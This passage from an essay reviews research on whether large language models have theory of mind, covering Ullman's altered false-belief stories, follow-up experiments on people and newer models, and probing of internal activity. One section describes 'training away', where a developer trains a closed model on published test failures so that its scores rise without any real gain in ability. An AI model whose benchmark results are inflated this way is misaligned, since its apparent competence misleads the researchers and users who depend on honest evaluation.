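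Psychologists disagree about whether people work this way. Some propose instead that we imagine ourselves in the other person's place, or that we read mental states directly from visible cues. This is a problem for computation-matching, because we can't fully check whether a model uses the human method until we know what that method is.

Hu and colleagues find that most studies that credit models with theory of mind test whether the models' answers match people's, while most studies that deny it use altered tasks to test whether the models reach their answers the way people do. Similarly, a review from China by Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), *Artificial theory of mind in large language models*, concludes that current models perform much as people do but through fundamentally different internal processes.

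Ullman's evidence is behavioural too, so the division between matching human behaviour and using the right method is not entirely clean. davinci-003 gave answers that he expected no person to give. If he was right about people, the model stopped matching human behaviour as soon as the stories changed. Altered tasks give only indirect evidence about a model's method, by showing how far its right answers extend. Hu and colleagues accept that any test must measure behaviour, and recommend tests built around a principle. In AGENT, a test they cite, a model can learn from scenes in which a figure saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. It is then tested on scenes in which the figure saves effort by going through a hole in a barrier, so a model that had only memorised bridges would fail.

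Their mirror-test robot also shows that the two options in Kosinski's dilemma are not the only ones. But we can't use it to determine which option is true of GPT-4. We know the robot doesn't recognize itself because its engineer wrote the rule it follows. We don't have that kind of knowledge about a language model, because nobody wrote the rule by which it answers questions about Sam.

### Training on published failures

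Ullman posted his eight stories but declined to supply a larger benchmark or a program for generating more. He feared that a model could be trained on a large set of examples and learn to pass the test, and that its success would not show what it had learned. In a footnote he apologised for probably "shooting future researchers in the foot" with his own paper.

Hu and colleagues call this problem "training away". The program in their multiplication example uses a lookup table. If someone adds every question it gets wrong to the table, its score keeps rising, but it never learns to multiply. A company that runs a closed model could similarly train it on published failures, and outsiders would see only the improvement. Hu and colleagues present this as a risk and give no evidence that any developer trained on Ullman's stories.

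Kosinski, by contrast, calls exposure to similar stories inevitable and central to his argument, because he argues that models acquire theory of mind from such stories. Learning from examples is not cheating if the learner can then handle unfamiliar cases. But a case stops being unfamiliar once it is published and developers can train on it.

The worry about training can also let a sceptic dismiss any result. Pang and colleagues treat a wrong answer about a transparent container as a sign that developers trained the model on false-belief tasks. A right answer may instead mean that they trained it on transparent containers. If training can always explain either answer, we can't learn anything from the test. Hu and colleagues recommend using frozen models, preferably open ones, that nobody updates after the test appears. If such a model predates Ullman's paper and gets the transparent bag right,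 its developers cannot have trained it on his version of the story.

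## Why models fail the altered tasks: experiments on people and newer models

Ullman tested one model on eight stories and assumed that people would find them easy. Other researchers have since used his alterations in larger experiments, tried them on newer models and given some of them to people.

### From eight stories to a failure rate

Kosinski had objected that eight hand-picked failures can't show how often a model fails. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) measured that rate in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, using up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's 40 original stories. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up subtle hints from its owner.

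Models other than davinci-003 also failed. GPT-4 answered 97.5% of questions about characters' beliefs correctly in the original transfer stories, but it got none right when the containers were transparent or when the object sat on the container instead of in it. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, cite a score of 18.8% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on contents stories with a transparent container. Guessing between the two words would have given about 50%, so the models favoured the wrong answer. GPT-4 said that a character who could see the truth was mistaken. Three-year-olds, who also score below chance, make the opposite error and say that a mistaken character knows the truth.

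GPT-4 did better on Ullman's other two changes to the transfer stories. It scored 83.3% when someone told the character about the move, and 68.8% when asked about the person who moved the object. But newer models were not always better. The older davinci-002 had scored 66.7% with transparent containers, 71.4% with objects on top of them, and 93.8% when asked about the person who moved the object.

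This decline fits poorly with Kosinski's view that rising scores on the standard stories were a sign of a growing general ability. But it doesn't show that davinci-002 understood people better. In these altered stories the character knows where the object is, so a model less inclined to predict false beliefs would do better without tracking anyone's mind.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why the newer models failed. People rarely write down the obvious, so training text contains few stories in which someone looks for an object where it plainly is. Developers also train chat models to be helpful, which may lead the models to treat every detail, such as a false label, as important. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. By that standard, people would also have to pass every task to count as having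 theory of mind.

### People fail two of the alterations

Strachan and colleagues checked this in November 2023. They took three transfer stories and made four of Ullman's changes to each. In one story, Lucy puts a carton of orange juice in a cupboard and goes to school, and Mia moves it to the fridge. Each of 757 people read a single story, so nobody could learn from one version how to answer another. The researchers gave the models each story 15 times, in a fresh chat each time.

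People passed when Mia phoned or texted Lucy to say that she would move the juice, and when the question was about Mia. They failed when the containers were transparent and when the juice stood on the furniture instead of inside it. Like the models, they tended to say that Lucy would look where she had left the juice. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B, an openly available model from Meta, failed both of these versions and the one with the phone call. LLaMA2-70B did consistently pass the question about Mia.

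Ullman's assumption was therefore wrong for two of his four changes to the story about John's cat. Strachan and colleagues point out that in both, Lucy can learn the truth only after she comes back, while a phone call changes her belief before she returns. People may take the question of where Lucy will look to mean where she heads as she walks in, which would make the cupboard a sensible answer. That explanation works less well for the juice on top of the furniture, because in those stories Lucy looks around the room first.

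The experiment included no misleading labels, so it didn't test Ullman's popcorn-bag stories. We don't know how many people would fail the transparent-bag story, so we have no human score to compare with the models' 18.8%.

Stories with a phone call show the clearest remaining difference between people and GPT-4, but GPT-4 failed them in one study and scored 83.3% in the other. Shapira and colleagues used an earlier version of GPT-4, different stories and multiple-choice questions, and they gave the model a worked example first. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so it is hard to say whether GPT-4 can update a character's belief after a phone call.

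### A test that misled in both directions

The altered stories were a side experiment in a larger study by Strachan and colleagues, which had 1,907 human participants in all. The study compared people and models on five tests: false beliefs, irony, indirect hints, stories involving, for example, lies or misdirection, and faux pas. GPT-4 matched people on the standard false-belief stories, where both made almost no mistakes, and beat them on irony, hints and the stories about misdirection. It did worse than people only on faux pas, which was the only test where LLaMA2-70B beat them.

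In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 correctly answered that Jill would feel hurt, but typically replied that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew, which is literally true.

The researchers considered whether GPT-4 couldn't infer what Lisa knew, couldn't choose between the possibilities, or favoured one but wouldn't commit to it. They then asked it whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 now answered every question correctly, which suggested that it had held back earlier out of caution. They suggest this caution may come from OpenAI's efforts to stop its models from making things up.

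"Didn't know" was always the right answer on this test, so a model that assumed everyone was ignorant would get full marks. The researchers therefore wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, suggested that the speaker did know, or gave no clue. People and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly. LLaMA2-70B answered much the same way when the speaker probably knew as when there was no clue, so its near-perfect score on the original test probably came from a bias towards assuming ignorance.

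A change to the question showed that GPT-4 had made the correct inference despite its low score. LLaMA2-70B had scored high without making that inference, which became clear only after a change to the stories.

### Finding the step that fails

Pi and colleagues did something similar for the transparent container. To get the right answer from the word "transparent", a reader has to infer that the contents are visible, that a character who reads the label also looks at the container, and that she recognises what she sees. They added these steps to the text one at a time, using 14 stories and collecting 20 answers to every version from each model.

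| Change to the transparent-container story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| The text adds that anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She then looks at it and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Explaining transparency made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion that models might fail because they don't know what "transparent" implies. Telling GPT-4 that the character looked at the container doubled its score, but the score was still below chance. GPT-4 did well only when the text said that the character recognised the contents.

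The extra sentence might have helped for a less interesting reason, such as putting more words between the label and the answer. Pi and colleagues tested this by having the character recognise what the *label* said, and GPT-4 scored only 27%. When she "visualizes" the contents instead of recognising them, GPT-4 scored 56%, so mentioning her mental state helped but did not account for the whole improvement. They devised these two checks after seeing the first results.

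The experiment also suggests how GPT-4 could pass Kosinski's open-container control and fail Ullman's transparent one. In Kosinski's control, the text states that Sam looks inside the bag, and the same version of GPT-4 then usually gave the right answer. In Ullman's story, the model has to infer that Sam has seen the popcorn and knows what it is. Kosinski's controls show that GPT-4 could use stated information about what a character had seen, but they are weaker evidence that it could infer what she had seen when the text didn't state it.

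### Which inferences belong to theory of mind?

Hu and colleagues argue that stories designed to trip up models can add complications that shift the test from theory of mind towards general reasoning. A model may then answer wrongly because of these extra demands rather than because it lacks theory of mind. Ullman is one of the three authors, so he is cautioning about his own method as well as defending the models.

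GPT-4's rise from 20% to 90% partly supports Pi and colleagues. The model could usually use the missing fact once the story stated it, so its original score underestimated its ability. Pi and colleagues also doubt that pattern matching alone explains the improvement, because the sentences they added didn't make the stories more like Kosinski's.

But they reply that the missing inferences are arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. The reply seems right for this task. GPT-4 gained a great deal from help with inferring that a woman who looks at ice cream will know it is ice cream, which is an inference about how people come to have beliefs. It gained nothing from help with the fact that light passes through clear plastic, which a test of theory of mind can reasonably supply.

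Someone could still define theory of mind more narrowly, as the ability to predict what people will do from their beliefs. On that definition, GPT-4 passed when the text stated what the character recognised. Premack and Woodruff's definition is closer to the broader one, because it requires an individual to attribute mental states, not just reason from ones it has been given. People who accept every number in the table can therefore still disagree about whether GPT-4's real score is 20% or 90%.

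### Do newer models still fail?

Recent descriptions of models as brittle often rely on tests of older models. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (October 2026), calls frontier models' performance brittle under simple changes to the tests. The studies it cites for the effect of such changes, by Ullman, by Shapira and colleagues, and another from 2023, all tested models from 2023 or earlier.

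De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested the newer models GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. These are reasoning models, which developers train to write out a chain of thought before answering. Because the models might have seen Ullman's stories in training, the researchers wrote a new story for each alteration. In one, Jake finds a see-through shoe box that contains toys but is labelled "nike shoes".

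The models got most of the questions right, including nearly all of those about the see-through shoe box. They also did well when a character heard the truth from someone else. Claude correctly answered all ten questions about these and two other alterations when it reasoned first, and seven when it didn't. Without reasoning, it answered that a label Jake had written himself would override his memory of putting toys in the box, then changed its answer when asked why.

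The exceptions were the two alterations that people had failed. The table compares results for the transfer stories.

| Change to the story | People, 2023 | GPT-4, same study | GPT-4, Kosinski's stories | Reasoning models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent containers | failed | failed | 0% | failed, with half marks for GPT-5 |
| Object on the container, not in it | failed | failed | 0% | all failed |
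| Someone tells the character about the move | passed | failed | 83.3% | all passed |

De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models failed because they can't picture the scene, and that picturing it would make the answer obvious. But people can picture a carton on top of a fridge, and they failed too. Claude explained one wrong answer by calling the story a "classic false belief task", which suggests that it was following a familiar plot. People may have been doing the same.

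On these two alterations, the newer models' wrong answers resemble people's, so they count in the models' favour if the goal is to match human behaviour. The evidence is thin, however, because there was only one new story for each alteration, and the people had read different ones.

Other results give more reason for doubt. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a set of reworded transfer stories. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. When another OpenAI model, o3-mini, used more reasoning, its false-belief score rose from 62.5% to 99.5% and its true-belief score fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, so its average stayed at 64%. The extra reasoning seems to have made the model more likely to call characters mistaken without making it better at telling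 when they were. Pang and colleagues predicted this kind of error. However, a later version of o1 improved somewhat on true beliefs when it reasoned more.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on standard transfer stories, pairing each false-belief version with a true-belief one. All the models had public weights, and the largest had about 32 billion parameters. Only 14 gave reliably different answers depending on whether the character had seen the object being moved. The models averaged 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%, and the best scored 74.5%. People scored 82.7%. Scores rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, so these results are a poor guide to the much stronger closed models, which the study did not test.

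The study also extends the earlier GPT-3 experiment, which tested whether patterns in language could explain how people answer. None of the 41 models' predictions fully accounted for the effect of a character's knowledge on people's answers. This makes it less likely that GPT-3 fell short only because it was too weak, though a stronger model might still succeed.

In that study, both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The word "thinks" may hint that John is wrong, as Kosinski suspected "believes" does. In all eight of Ullman's stories, davinci-003 gave the wrong answer a higher probability after "thinks" or "believes" than after the less direct prompt. Some of that difference may therefore come from a language habit that people share.

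### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's internal activity. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues of two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Zhu's team trained probes, simple programs that predict something from a model's internal activity, and could recover separately what a character believed and what was true. When they pushed the activity in the directions the probes had found, a technique called steering, the models' scores changed, even on tasks not used to train the probes. This is better evidence that a model keeps track of two points of view and uses them than a test score alone. A second 2024 study, by Bortoletto and colleagues, found that changes in wording that shouldn't matter easily disturbed the internal record of a character's belief, while the record of what was true was fairly stable. Whether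 any of this counts as theory of mind depends on the definition. Zhu's finding may be enough if the term requires only a usable record of what others believe, but if it requires the method humans use, we can't judge until psychologists settle what that method is.
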